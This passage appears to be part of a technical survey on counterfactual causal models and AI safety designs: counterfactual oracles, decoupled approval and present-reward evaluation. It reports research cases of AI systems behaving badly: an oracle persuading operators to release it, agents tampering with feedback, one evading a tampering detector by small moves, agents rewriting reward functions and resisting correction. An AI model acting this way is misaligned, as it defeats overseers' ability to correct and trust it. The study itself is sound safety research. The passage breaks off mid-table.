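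De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, treats counterfactuals as a matter of choice. In one example, a patient takes a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5, when the average is 7.8 at that dose and 9.7 at a dose of 6. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, this patient would have scored 6.9 at the higher dose. If the ranking reverses, the score would have been 12.6. A trial would give the same results in both cases. De Lara's method separates the testable part of a model from the counterfactual part, which analysts choose rather than estimate and can change without affecting the testable part. De Lara defends making such choices because ideas like harm and individual fairness depend on them. A sceptic will reply that an agent designed this way avoids harm only in a sense that its designer picked.

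### Separating the parts of an action

Sceptics have proposed several replacements for path-specific effects. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser suggest dividing an action into components that act along different paths. Suppose each post consists of a thumbnail, which attracts clicks but doesn't affect opinions, and a message, which affects clicks only by changing opinions. A platform could then show users the thumbnail from the polarising post with the message from the inert one. Their click rate would be the nested quantity that the mediation formula is meant to calculate.

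A trial of the mixed post would distinguish the original population, where this rate is 0.35, from the variant in the first section, where it is 0.40, without anyone having to set users' opinions directly. The river blindness example allows a similar trial, in which people decide whether to take ivermectin before they hear that a clinic has opened. With the numbers above, 20% would lose vision, showing that the formula's 25% was wrong.

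The drawback is that the new definition addresses a different question. The original concerned all of a post's effects through opinion, while the new one concerns the effects of a message separated from its thumbnail. There may be no separable components in a video that people watch because its argument is persuasive, or in a post that works by making people angry. The designer must also know that the components work as described. A trial can check whether thumbnails change the rate of extreme opinions, but it is harder to show that messages affect clicks only through opinion.

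### Single-world graphs

Richardson and Robins developed a kind of causal graph for the single-world models mentioned in the first section. The graph splits each variable that researchers intervene on into the value it would have taken naturally and the value they assign. If they show everyone the polarising post and then set opinions to o, the graph contains O(polar), the opinion that the post would have produced, and U(polar, o), the resulting click. It may show that these two are independent, which an experiment could in principle check by recording each user's opinion just before changing it. No single-world graph contains both O(polar) and O(inert), so none can represent independence between a click in one world and an opinion in the other.

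A designer who uses these graphs can still require that the recommender not raise the rate of extreme opinions, either overall or among the users it would normally show a particular post. The designer can also ask about clicks with everyone's opinion set to the same value. But the designer can't get a definite answer about clicks with each user's opinion as the inert post would have left it, only a range from 0.2 to 0.4.

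### Sending information along one path

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, propose a replacement that also works when there is a recanting witness. They treat each arrow in the graph as a channel that carries information. Their "path intervention" sends information about the changed action along one path, while the other channels carry what they would have carried without the change. It then computes each variable on the path with a fresh, independent copy of its noise.

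In the anger example, the path of interest runs from the post through anger to clicks. After the polarising post, 30% of users on this path are angry. Opinions follow the inert post, which leaves 10% extreme. Because the noise is fresh, the two are independent, and the click rate is

1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37

in both models, whereas the original definition gives 0.30 in Model 1 and 0.40 in Model 2.

Recording anger, the recanting witness, reveals that the effect is unidentifiable but does not cause the problem. If we leave anger out of the graph, it becomes a hidden common cause of opinions and clicks, and the independence assumption behind the simpler calculation is false. This answers Gong and Zhu, who find it strange that recording an additional variable can make an effect unidentifiable, since more information ought to help.

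Experiments can determine the new quantity. However, like the fresh draws of the policy baseline, it pairs one user's reaction with another user's opinion. It can therefore remove an incentive, but it does not measure how many clicks the recommender would have received from the same users if their opinions had been left alone.

### Facts that no data could reveal

Defenders of counterfactuals point out that physicists often make similar claims. Nobody can observe the current that would have flowed through a wire at a given moment if the voltage had been higher, but physicists can calculate it using a law they can test on other occasions. Similarly, if the assistant cancels Alice's investment and is too small a trader to move the market, Alice can look up the price later and calculate the return she missed. In both cases, a mechanism that people can test elsewhere determines what would have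 happened. For users' opinions, the available tests determine only the rates after each post.

Courts ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and De Lara notes that French law recognises fairness only at the level of the individual. Both can seem to favour counterfactual definitions. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that American malpractice law, as they read it, demands near certainty. If every patient with certain features would die with a treatment and live without it, ordinary death rates are enough to show that the treatment was to blame. They add that a patient may privately care about unobservable types, but a regulator who builds them into a rule makes everyone else accept them too.

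In the running example, the disagreement is about a, the share of users who would be extreme after either post. If a is a fact about users, the polarising post turns a definite share of them extreme, and a definition of harm can be correct even though nobody can check how it applies. If a is not a fact about users, the designer who picks its value is choosing part of the definition of harm. For a penalty below 0.23 or above 0.35 per user turned extreme, the recommender shows the same post whatever the value of a. For a penalty in between, the designer has to decide whether a safety definition may depend on facts about individuals that no data could reveal.

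## The view that counterfactuals can be measured, assumed or bounded

The previous section assumed an experiment in which someone chooses a post and everything downstream responds to that choice. Some researchers have designed experiments that intervene more selectively and can measure a few counterfactuals that ordinary trials can't. Others accept that a counterfactual can't be measured and add an assumption that fixes its value. A third group calculates the range of values it could take and checks whether the decision would change within that range.

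### Sending different values to different mechanisms

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes an auditor who suspects that an automated speeding-ticket system, which analyses traffic footage, penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, because other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditor therefore wants to know how often a driver would get a ticket if the footage showed a red car moving as that driver would have driven a blue one. In the notation used so far, this is Ticket(red, Speed(blue)), which has the same form as U(polar, O(inert)). If hidden factors, such as obstacles on the road, affect both speed and the ticket decision, randomly assigning drivers to red or blue cars does not reveal this frequency.

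The auditor can find out by editing the video. The driver drives a blue car, the auditor recolours it red in the footage, and the system decides whether to issue a ticket. The driver chose the speed in a blue car, while the system's decision responds to a red one. The speed and the decision belong to the same trip, so any hidden factors that link them stay in place. The auditor must assume that the choice of colour is unrelated to those hidden factors, but not that the noise behind speed is independent of the noise behind tickets.

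Raghavan and Bareinboim call this counterfactual randomization. Ordinary randomization replaces a variable's value for every mechanism that depends on it, while counterfactual randomization replaces it only for selected mechanisms and leaves the rest with the natural value. One way to do this is to find and randomize a feature, like the colour of the pixels, that carries all the information about the variable to one mechanism. The other is to record what someone was about to choose and then randomize what they get, a procedure that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl introduced in 2015. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a trial design based on this procedure. In the last section's drug example, the records of what men would choose for themselves contained the same kind of information.

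Such data can improve decisions. In one of Raghavan and Bareinboim's simulations, a social media user chooses each evening between a phone and a desktop computer, and the platform exploits the user's moods. A user who follows their inclination stays within a self-imposed time limit on 65% of evenings, and one who chooses at random does so on 70%. The figure rises to 75% if the user first notes their inclination and then uses whichever device has worked best after that inclination. It reaches 80% if the user also logs in on a random device to see which advertisements appear before making the final choice.

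### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Even in this kind of experiment, a case can go through each mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug can take an antidote and start again, but may have developed a tolerance, so the second attempt is in effect a trial on a new patient.

Raghavan and Bareinboim call a counterfactual distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions produces samples from it, no matter which model with the given causal graph is true. Their criterion assumes the experimenter has the best possible access and can set a variable separately for each mechanism it feeds directly. We list every variable the counterfactual depends on, along with the interventions that affect that variable. The distribution is realizable if and only if no variable appears in the list under two different interventions.

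Applied to the examples so far, the criterion gives these results.

| Quantity | What the experiment must produce for one case | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the polarising post, with opinions as the inert post would leave them | O(inert) and U(polar, o) | yes |
| Share of users the polarising post turns extreme | O(inert) and O(polar) | no |
| The same click rate when anger affects both opinions and clicks | anger(inert) and anger(polar) | no |
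| Score of layout *a* in the news app | S(ā) and S(a) | no |
| Counterfactual fairness of the grade predictor | the applicant's school, and their school had their race been different | no |

The first row is the quantity behind a simple instrumental control incentive. An experiment that sampled it would build the two copies of the decision that Everitt, Fox and colleagues asked readers to imagine. It would also test the independence assumption behind the mediation formula, which gives a click rate of 0.35. A measured rate of 0.40 would show that the assumption was false. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) develops this idea by defining a class of causal graphs whose assumptions all concern realizable distributions, so experiments could in principle refute any of them.

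Getting the required access to a recommender's users is difficult because opinions and clicks both come from one person looking at one screen. The designer would need something like the separable thumbnail and message described in the last section. Access is easier to get when the channels end in different places. If an agent's actions reach a human overseer only through a log, testers can carry out one action and log another to measure how much of the agent's reward comes through the overseer's reaction.

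No amount of access helps with the other rows. In the anger example, the experimenter would have to make a user's clicks depend on the anger they would feel after the polarising post, and their opinions depend on the anger they would feel after the inert post, but the user can't be both angry and not angry. Leaving anger out of the graph would make the quantity look realizable without making the experiment possible. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues has the same problem whenever its recanting witness, the robust state just after the first action, would respond differently to the action and the default.

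Some counterfactual measures of fairness can be estimated by experiment. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for scholarships. The college wants to know whether candidates who pass the first screen and fail the second would still fail it if they were of another race. Testers can put one name on the CV that goes to the admissions model and a different name on the copy that goes to the scholarship model. In 1,000 simulations, classifiers trained to meet ordinary experimental measures of fairness still discriminated by more than 5% about half the time, while nearly all of those trained to meet the counterfactual measure stayed within that limit. The method assumes that only the name on the CV reveals race, which isn't true for the grade predictor because race affects which school an applicant attended.

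### What can be calculated from counterfactual data

A quantity that no experiment samples directly might still be calculated from several that experiments do sample. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding such calculations. It takes a causal graph, a counterfactual question and a list of available data, which may include results from counterfactual randomization. It returns a formula whenever one exists and fails otherwise. Earlier algorithms, including Shpitser and Pearl's, accepted only data from passive observation and ordinary experiments.

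The same paper proves that if the causal graph is the only assumption, no counterfactual probability outside the realizable set can be calculated exactly from data inside it. So a designer who assumes only the graph can neither measure nor calculate the exact share of users turned extreme, or the exact score of layout *a*. The theorem covers individual probabilities, and a combination of them may still be identifiable. For instance, the benefit of the polarising post minus its harm was −0.2 in every model, although neither the benefit nor the harm could be determined separately.

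Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, treat split inputs as actions an agent can choose. In their example, a patient's health report goes to both a physician and an AI tool, and the two assessments determine the treatment. A reporting interface could send the physician a description of the patient's present health and send the tool a description of the health the patient might expect after taking up regular exercise. The agent then learns which pair of reports leads to the best outcomes. Park and Lee's algorithm discards pairs that are equivalent to others or can't be better than them, and always keeps at least one optimal choice. They list the experimental capabilities the agent needs as explicit assumptions, because a counterfactual can be clearly defined mathematically and still be unavailable in practice.

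### Monotone noise

Where measurement is impossible, an analyst can assume the missing value. The most common assumption is monotonicity, which for the two posts means that everyone who moves does so in the same direction. The noise monotonicity that Triantafyllou and colleagues use extends this to variables with more than two values. It requires the possible outcomes to be ordered and assumes that, for any fixed values of the causes, a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome.

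In the opinion example, we can give each user a susceptibility between 0 and 1, spread evenly over the population. Users above 0.9 become extreme after the inert post, and users above 0.7 become extreme after the polarising one. This gives Model 1, in which 10% of users would become extreme after either post, 20% would become extreme only after the polarising post, and there are no contrarians.

Triantafyllou and colleagues give a general formula. If X(c₁), X(c₂) and so on are the values that a variable would take under different settings of its causes, then

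P(X(c₁) = x₁, X(c₂) = x₂, …) = max(0, minᵢ P(X ≤ xᵢ | cᵢ) − maxᵢ P(X < xᵢ | cᵢ))

For users who would be moderate after the inert post and extreme after the polarising one, the formula gives min(0.9, 1) − max(0, 0.7) = 0.2. For contrarians, the difference is min(1, 0.7) − max(0.9, 0) = −0.2, so the formula gives 0.

No data on posts, opinions and clicks could have refuted this choice. If the real population followed Model 2, every experiment would give the same results, and the designer would report that the post turned 20% of users extreme when it had turned 30%. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that monotone noise can fit the data from any multi-agent decision process, however the outcomes are ordered. Their construction draws a number between 0 and 1 for each variable and picks the lowest outcome whose cumulative probability reaches that number.

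Data on another variable could reveal the mistake. Suppose the contrarians in Model 2 all live in the countryside and few other users do. A trial that recorded where people live would show that the polarising post makes rural users more moderate and everyone else more extreme. But the analyst could then add location to the model and assume monotone noise within each group, and the new data could not refute that assumption either.

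### Orderings, Gumbel noise and one-to-one mechanisms

The choice of ordering affects the answer when there are three outcomes, but not when there are two. Suppose a news app has three channels and changes its layout.

| Channel | Share of users, old layout | Share of users, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 20% | 20% |
| Green | 80% | 60% |
| Red | 0% | 20% |

With monotone noise, if the order is Blue, Green, Red, 20% of users switch channel, all from Green to Red. If the order is Green, Blue, Red, 20% switch from Green to Blue and another 20% also switch from Blue to Red, so 40% switch in total. Both models fit the data perfectly, and channels have no natural order that would give a reason to prefer one.

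The Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed for counterfactuals in 2019, does not require choosing an order. Each option's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The option with the highest score occurs, which reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To work out what would have happened under the new layout, we keep each user's random numbers and change only the probabilities. In the three-channel example, about 23% of users switch.

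Oberst and Sontag justified the Gumbel-max model by counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome changes from one option to another only if the second has become more likely relative to the first. For a variable with two values, stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model also selects Model 1 in the opinion example. But Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that stability does not identify counterfactuals in general. Answers of 20%, 40% and 23% are all consistent with it. Without any assumption, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

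Another assumption is that mechanisms are bijective, meaning that once the causes are fixed, each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. The analyst can then work out the noise from what happened and rerun the mechanism with the same noise and different causes. Unlike the previous assumptions, this one can be tested for opinions, and it is false. If it held, a yes-or-no opinion would allow only two noise values, so the rates of extreme opinion after the two posts would have to be equal or add up to 1, but they are 0.1 and 0.3.

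For continuous outcomes, bijectivity can hold and still leave the counterfactual open. De Lara's medical example, in which a patient's health score at a higher dose would have been either 6.9 or 12.6, comes from two models of this kind. With m(dose) for the average score at each dose, they are

health = m(dose) + noise

health = m(dose) + noise for doses below 5, and m(dose) − noise for doses above 5

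Both are one-to-one and predict the same trial results. Only the first satisfies monotonicity, because writing a model as an average plus noise already assumes that patients keep their rank.

### Agent-specific effects

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply monotone noise to their sepsis example, where a clinician can override an AI's suggestions. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C, the patient did badly, and suggesting E would have led to a better outcome. To find out how much of the improvement would have come through the clinician, the analyst takes three steps.

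1. Draw values of the noise that are consistent with everything that happened to this patient.
2. Rerun the case with E as the first suggestion, and record what the clinician does at every later step.
3. Rerun it again with the AI's original suggestions and the clinician's actions from step 2, and record the outcome.

Averaging over many draws and subtracting the actual outcome gives the clinician-specific effect. This effect combines three courses of events, whereas an ordinary path-specific effect combines two. Even the simpler version, which concerns the average patient, has a recanting witness whenever the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Experiments can't identify it, but assuming monotone noise does, because that assumption determines which noise values to draw in step 1.

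In simulations with a fairly trusting clinician, the researchers looked at alternative suggestions that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8. For nearly 40% of them, the effect through the clinician alone exceeded 0.75. Someone judging the AI by the total effect would have blamed it for outcomes that depended largely on the clinician's reaction.

The team also measured how wrong the answers become when the assumption fails. This check requires knowing the true noise, which nobody knows for real clinicians, so they used a simple game in which six agents move through a graph. Errors of up to 0.05 in the agents' estimated behaviour made little difference. The wrong ordering of the agents' moves could cause large errors, but an exact reversal of the true ordering did not, because it leaves the same outcomes paired with each other.

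### Proxies, substitutes and transport maps

Recent statistical work has relaxed some other assumptions behind path-specific effects. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether prenatal care reduces premature births by preventing pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder. Smoking is a recanting witness, because care may lead women to stop smoking, which may affect both pre-eclampsia and the timing of the birth. Experiences of violence and racism may influence all of these variables, but the birth records don't include those experiences. The paper uses pairs of recorded variables as proxies for them. The proxies must reflect every relevant difference in the hidden variables.

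Their method still assumes cross-world independence, now among women with the same hidden experiences. It also measures only the path from care to pre-eclampsia that avoids smoking. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* uses proxies for the witness itself, under the same two restrictions. A platform that can't record anger could apply its methods using a proxy such as the tone of users' replies. But proxies would not show how the anger a user would feel after one post relates to the anger they would feel after seeing another instead.

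One way to avoid the pairing is to replace the witness's value in one of its two roles with a random draw from the same distribution, which some statisticians call a "recanting twin". Experiments can then identify the effect along each path. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* tests how well these substitute effects match the originals. They agree exactly in linear models where the witness and the mediator don't interact. In 320 simulated settings without such restrictions, the two disagreed about an effect's sign 5% to 43% of the time, depending on the scenario, and about which of two paths mattered more 15% to 56% of the time. The disagreement depended heavily on the correlation between the witness's two potential values, which nobody can observe. But the paper also shows how to calculate limits on the gap from data, so in a favourable case researchers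 could show that the substitute is close enough.

"Keeping one's rank" has no obvious meaning for outcomes with many dimensions, such as images. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) defines it with optimal transport, which here means moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total squared distance. Under some conditions on the distributions, exactly one map does this, and it generalises rank preservation to many dimensions. The paper also shows that one-to-one mechanisms are not enough to identify counterfactuals in this setting, because rotating the noise can leave all the data unchanged while altering the counterfactuals.

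The map is unique only because the researchers chose that cost and assumed that people follow it. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluating counterfactual statements rests "on conviction, on choices". *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) tries to replace the single ordering with a requirement that the hidden disturbances in two models match one to one. In its simulated robot tasks, models without such a match can agree on every visible movement but differ on which friction or contact produced it, so they rerun different hidden episodes.

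Some papers on generating counterfactuals avoid these assumptions by estimating only population-level quantities. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) estimates the distribution of outcomes a population would have under a treatment, and notes that only counterfactuals about individual units need untestable cross-world assumptions. Taylor's proposal and the natural shifts objective need only population-level distributions.

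### When bounds are enough to choose an action

The third approach, which statisticians call partial identification, computes the smallest and largest values the missing quantity can take across all models that fit the data. The bounds on *a* in the first section are a simple example. For larger problems, researchers use computer searches. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), for instance, repeatedly samples models that fit the data and records the value of a fairness measure in each.

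A designer may not need the exact value. Let V(a) and V(b) be the scores of two actions, which depend on the unknown model. Action a is better for certain if V(a) − V(b) is positive in every model that fits the data. If V(a) is at least L and V(b) is at most H, then

V(a) − V(b) ≥ L − H

so it is enough that L is greater than H. Park and Lee use this rule to discard actions before an agent starts learning, with bounds computed from data collected in other environments. In one of their simulated tasks, causal structure reduced nine possible actions to six and the bounds removed two more. The agent's total loss from choosing inferior actions over 10,000 rounds fell from 247 with all nine actions to 13 with the remaining four, although the four-action agent also used a different learning rule. With the learning rule held fixed, removing the last two actions reduced the loss from 38 to 13.

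The rule is sufficient but not always necessary, because both scores may depend on the same unknown. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.25 for each user whom the polarising post turns extreme. The post then scores between 0.375 and 0.40. A version with an irritating banner that reduces clicks by 0.01 and doesn't affect opinions scores between 0.365 and 0.39. These ranges overlap, but the version without the banner scores 0.01 higher in every model. If one score is known exactly and the bounds on the other are as tight as possible, the rule is also necessary.

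Suppose that, in the original choice between two posts, the polarising post gains g extra clicks per user and the penalty is λ for each user turned extreme. The polarising post is better when g/λ exceeds the share of users it turns extreme. That share lies between max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p), where p and q are the rates of extreme opinion after the inert and polarising posts. These bounds settle the choice unless g/λ falls between them. With g = 0.07 and bounds of 0.2 and 0.3, the choice is unsettled for penalties between about 0.23 and 0.35, the values found earlier.

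Bounds can settle a choice even when there is a recanting witness. In the anger example, the polarising post scores 0.30 on the path-specific objective in Model 1, 0.40 in Model 2, and somewhere in between in every other compatible model. The inert post makes 10% of users angry, and only they click, so it scores 0.10, which is lower than the polarising post's score in every compatible model.

In the two-channel news app, where the best action depended on whether users choose by presenter or by position, bounds don't show which layout is better. Layout *b* scores exactly 0.5 and layout *a* scores anywhere from 0 to 1, so the difference runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Counterfactual randomization would not narrow this range, because each user chooses a channel once, under one layout, and everything after that choice works identically in both populations. A designer who wants the best guaranteed score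 would pick *b*, while one who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would be indifferent, since either choice could be worse by 0.5. Assuming monotone noise would make *a* clearly better, but that advantage would come entirely from the assumption.

### How much counterfactual data narrow the bounds

In their 2026 paper, Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that extra data can never widen the tightest possible bounds, and they run two simulations to measure how much the bounds shrink. The first is a version of the speeding-ticket audit with three car colours and 10,000 samples from each kind of experiment. Ordinary data gave only a range for the nested probability that the auditor wants. Adding data from edited footage reduced the range to a single value, 0.686, which was correct. The simulation also bounded the probability that a driver whose car colour and ticket result are known would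 have got a ticket in a car of another colour. This quantity is not realizable, because it involves two ticket decisions for the same driver. Its range became much narrower but did not shrink to a single value. The second simulation used five randomly generated models and gave similar results.

In the second simulation, an addiction programme must decide whether to offer counselling. The value of offering it depends on the type of participant. For example, some would recover only with counselling, while others would recover either way. With ordinary data, the average benefit per participant can only be bounded between −1.3 and 1.6, so the programme can't tell whether to offer counselling to everyone or to no one. Raghavan and Bareinboim then separate participants by whether they would normally have received counselling. The benefit is between 5.7 and 11.6 for those who would not, and between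 −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would. The programme should therefore offer counselling to the first group but not the second.

The gain in this case comes from making a separate decision for each group, not from better data. Participants either receive counselling or don't, so by the averaging argument from the first section, each group's recovery rates can be calculated from an ordinary trial and records of normal practice. The reported intervals are consistent with this. If about 15% of participants would normally go without counselling, the weighted average of the two groups' ranges is −1.3 to 1.6, the same as the range for the whole population. To decide separately for each group, the programme has to find out what each participant would normally have received before it decides whether to override it.

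## Whether oracles, feedback schemes and shutdown rules need counterfactuals

Several proposals for safe AI have "counterfactual" in their names or motivation, but experiments can determine everything they require. A randomised trial is enough if a design uses only averages that can be estimated from separate episodes, and doesn't have to combine two outcomes of the same episode, such as what a company earned after investors read a forecast and what it would have earned had nobody read it.

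### The counterfactual oracle

An AI oracle only answers questions, but its answers can still affect what happens. In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues imagine a respected oracle that predicts a company's bankruptcy. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) also worry that a very capable oracle could write answers that persuade people to release it from its restrictions.

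Their counterfactual oracle works as follows.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that will be measurable later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device hides the answer with some small probability.
4. If the answer is not hidden, the operators give the oracle a reward of 0 and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until F is known and pays the oracle a score, S(F, o), for accuracy.

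Let I be 1 when the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

E[I × S(F, o)] = P(I = 1) × E[S(F, o) | I = 1]

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², for which the best answer is the average value of F. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by answering E[F | I = 1], the average value of F when its answer is hidden. A hidden answer cannot influence F, and the oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, even if that answer leads to its release.

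Because the device chooses at random, the hidden episodes are a fair sample of all episodes, so

E[F | I = 1] = E[F | do(unread)]

This is a quantity at the intervention level. Randomisation is essential because if the operators hid only the answers that looked dull, the average over hidden episodes could differ from the average if every answer were hidden.

A question about one particular episode is much harder to answer. Suppose 20% of companies fail when nobody reads the oracle's forecast, and 50% fail when people read a gloomy one. The oracle needs only the first figure. But someone might ask whether a company that failed after people read a gloomy forecast would have survived had nobody read it. By the bounds in the first section, between 60% and 100% of such companies would have survived, and hiding more forecasts would not narrow that range.

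The usual drawing of the design can obscure this difference. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. They connect the reward only to the second. This makes it look as though the oracle needs both outcomes of one episode. *Understanding Agent Incentives* has a separate diagram for each result of a coin flip. In one, the world does not affect the reward, and in the other, the answer does not affect the world. But both papers describe an oracle that maximises E[S(F(unread), o)], which contains only one potential outcome.

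### What the oracle's safety costs

The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the device hides 1% of them, 10,000 questions produce 100 scored answers. Hiding more would speed up training but leave fewer answers for people to use. The automatic system must also measure F when nobody has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment in the episodes where the answer is hidden.

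Another drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when the prediction was hidden. When people saw the prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would otherwise have earned 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. Under these rules, a perfectly trained oracle's published predictions are too low by 30% of what the company would have earned had the prediction stayed hidden.

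An oracle trained on published predictions could have accurately predicted 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The design is meant to prevent this self-fulfilling prediction, but an investor might still prefer it, because the company would actually earn 10.5 if it were published.

For other questions, we want the oracle to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we hope its predictions will turn out false because people act on them.

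Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, always has its answers read but can choose only from a short list of safe ones. They recommend it for questions where reading the answer does not change which answer is best. A trial could check this condition by sometimes giving a blank answer, so it is also at the intervention level. The condition fails easily. Suppose the oracle must name the most profitable of the 26 companies, and naming a company raises its profit by 30%. Any of the top six would then come first if named, because even the sixth would rise from 20 to 26.

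Oracles can also affect each other. Suppose the device hides one oracle's answer and the operators respond by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's best answer is then a forecast for a world in which people may read the second oracle's answer. Learning what happens when nobody reads either answer requires hiding both in the same episode. If two devices each hide 1% of answers independently, this happens on average once in 10,000 episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore tell operators not to ask again after an erasure, and suggest using a single erasure for a whole batch of questions. Earlier episodes can matter too, because investors may still be acting on last week's published forecast when this week's is hidden. The experiment then measures the effect of hiding one answer when people have read most of the others.

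In Holtman's version of the oracle, people read every real answer. The designer edits a model of the world to create a "planning world" in which nobody reads the answer, and the oracle chooses the answer that scores best there. The oracle still maximises E[S(F(unread), o)], so it needs no counterfactual about a particular episode. But it no longer generates data on unread answers, so its estimate has to come from the model or from records made before the oracle existed.

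### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

An agent that learns from human feedback may gain by interfering with that feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) try to prevent this by separating the action the agent takes from the action it asks about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes the first, a, and asks an overseer about the second, k. The overseer reports how good k would be in the current situation, including its long-term consequences. Training then makes k more or less likely, depending on the report.

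Suppose the agent can gather apples, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper with the device that transmits the ratings, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating comes through. An agent that gets feedback on its own actions receives 1 for gathering and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers half the time, the average ratings it receives are

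gathering: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

tampering: 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Tampering raises both ratings equally, so the rating for gathering stays 1 higher however often the agent tampers. Uesato and colleagues prove that, when corruption has this form, the average training update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback.

The method needs the average report about k when the agent does a, with a and k drawn independently. Each episode supplies one such report, so this is an intervention-level quantity. The overseer has to judge an action that the agent may not have taken, which requires forecasting what k usually leads to in such a situation, not working out how this particular episode would have gone. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast may be hard, since the overseer doesn't see the results of k.

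The proof fails if tampering raises only the ratings for tampering. In the example, a query about gathering would then always return 1, and a query about tampering would return 10 times the rate at which the agent tampers. Training would encourage tampering once the agent did it more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work despite such "self-aggrandizing" actions if they are rare enough, and in this example it does.

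They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
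| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing long-run rewards with approval of single actions accounts for most of the improvement, and decoupling reduces tampering to the level of an agent that gains nothing from it. The agent with the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment does not show how well human overseers would do.

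### Judging by the present reward function

Designers often need to change a reward function while an agent is running, either to correct a mistake or because the agent is still learning what people want. The agent may then be able to earn more by influencing the change. In the remedy mentioned earlier, which Everitt and colleagues also describe, the agent simulates the states each policy would lead to and scores them with its present reward function. It maximises

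E[R(h(π); θ_now)]

where h(π) is the history that policy π produces and θ_now is the present reward function. This involves one course of events and a stored function, so it is at the intervention level.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses the running example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. Suppose the agent can deliver either one diamond or three rocks, and can also rewrite its reward function to count rocks as +1. An ordinary agent would rewrite the function and deliver the rocks for a reward of 3. An agent that evaluates plans with its present reward function would score that plan at −3, so it would deliver the diamond for a reward of 1.

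But if the user later realises they wanted rocks, the current function scores the user's correction just as badly. So an agent that expects to deliver rocks after being corrected has a reason to prevent the correction.

### Reward functions that would have been learned

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) explain an alternative with three instructions to an agent about an envelope. The first is to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't affect. The second is to maximise whatever reward function the envelope contains an hour from now, so the agent can write its own. The third is to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. In the third case, the agent can still write a message, but that doesn't change what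 it is supposed to maximise.

With π₀ as the default policy, here staying switched off, the third instruction asks for

E[R(h(π); θ(π₀))]

This has the same form as the path-specific objective, with the reward function in place of the delicate state. It combines a history in which the agent is on with the message the same person would have written if the agent had been off, so it is at the counterfactual level.

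Armstrong and colleagues define the quantity by averaging over possible "environments". If an environment specifies only probabilities, the history and the message are independent given the environment, and experiments that identify the environment are enough to determine the quantity. If it specifies exactly how everything responds to each action, it serves as the noise term in a structural causal model, and the quantity depends on how the responses to different actions are paired.

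In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks.

| | Parents always agree | Parents answer independently |
|---|---|---|
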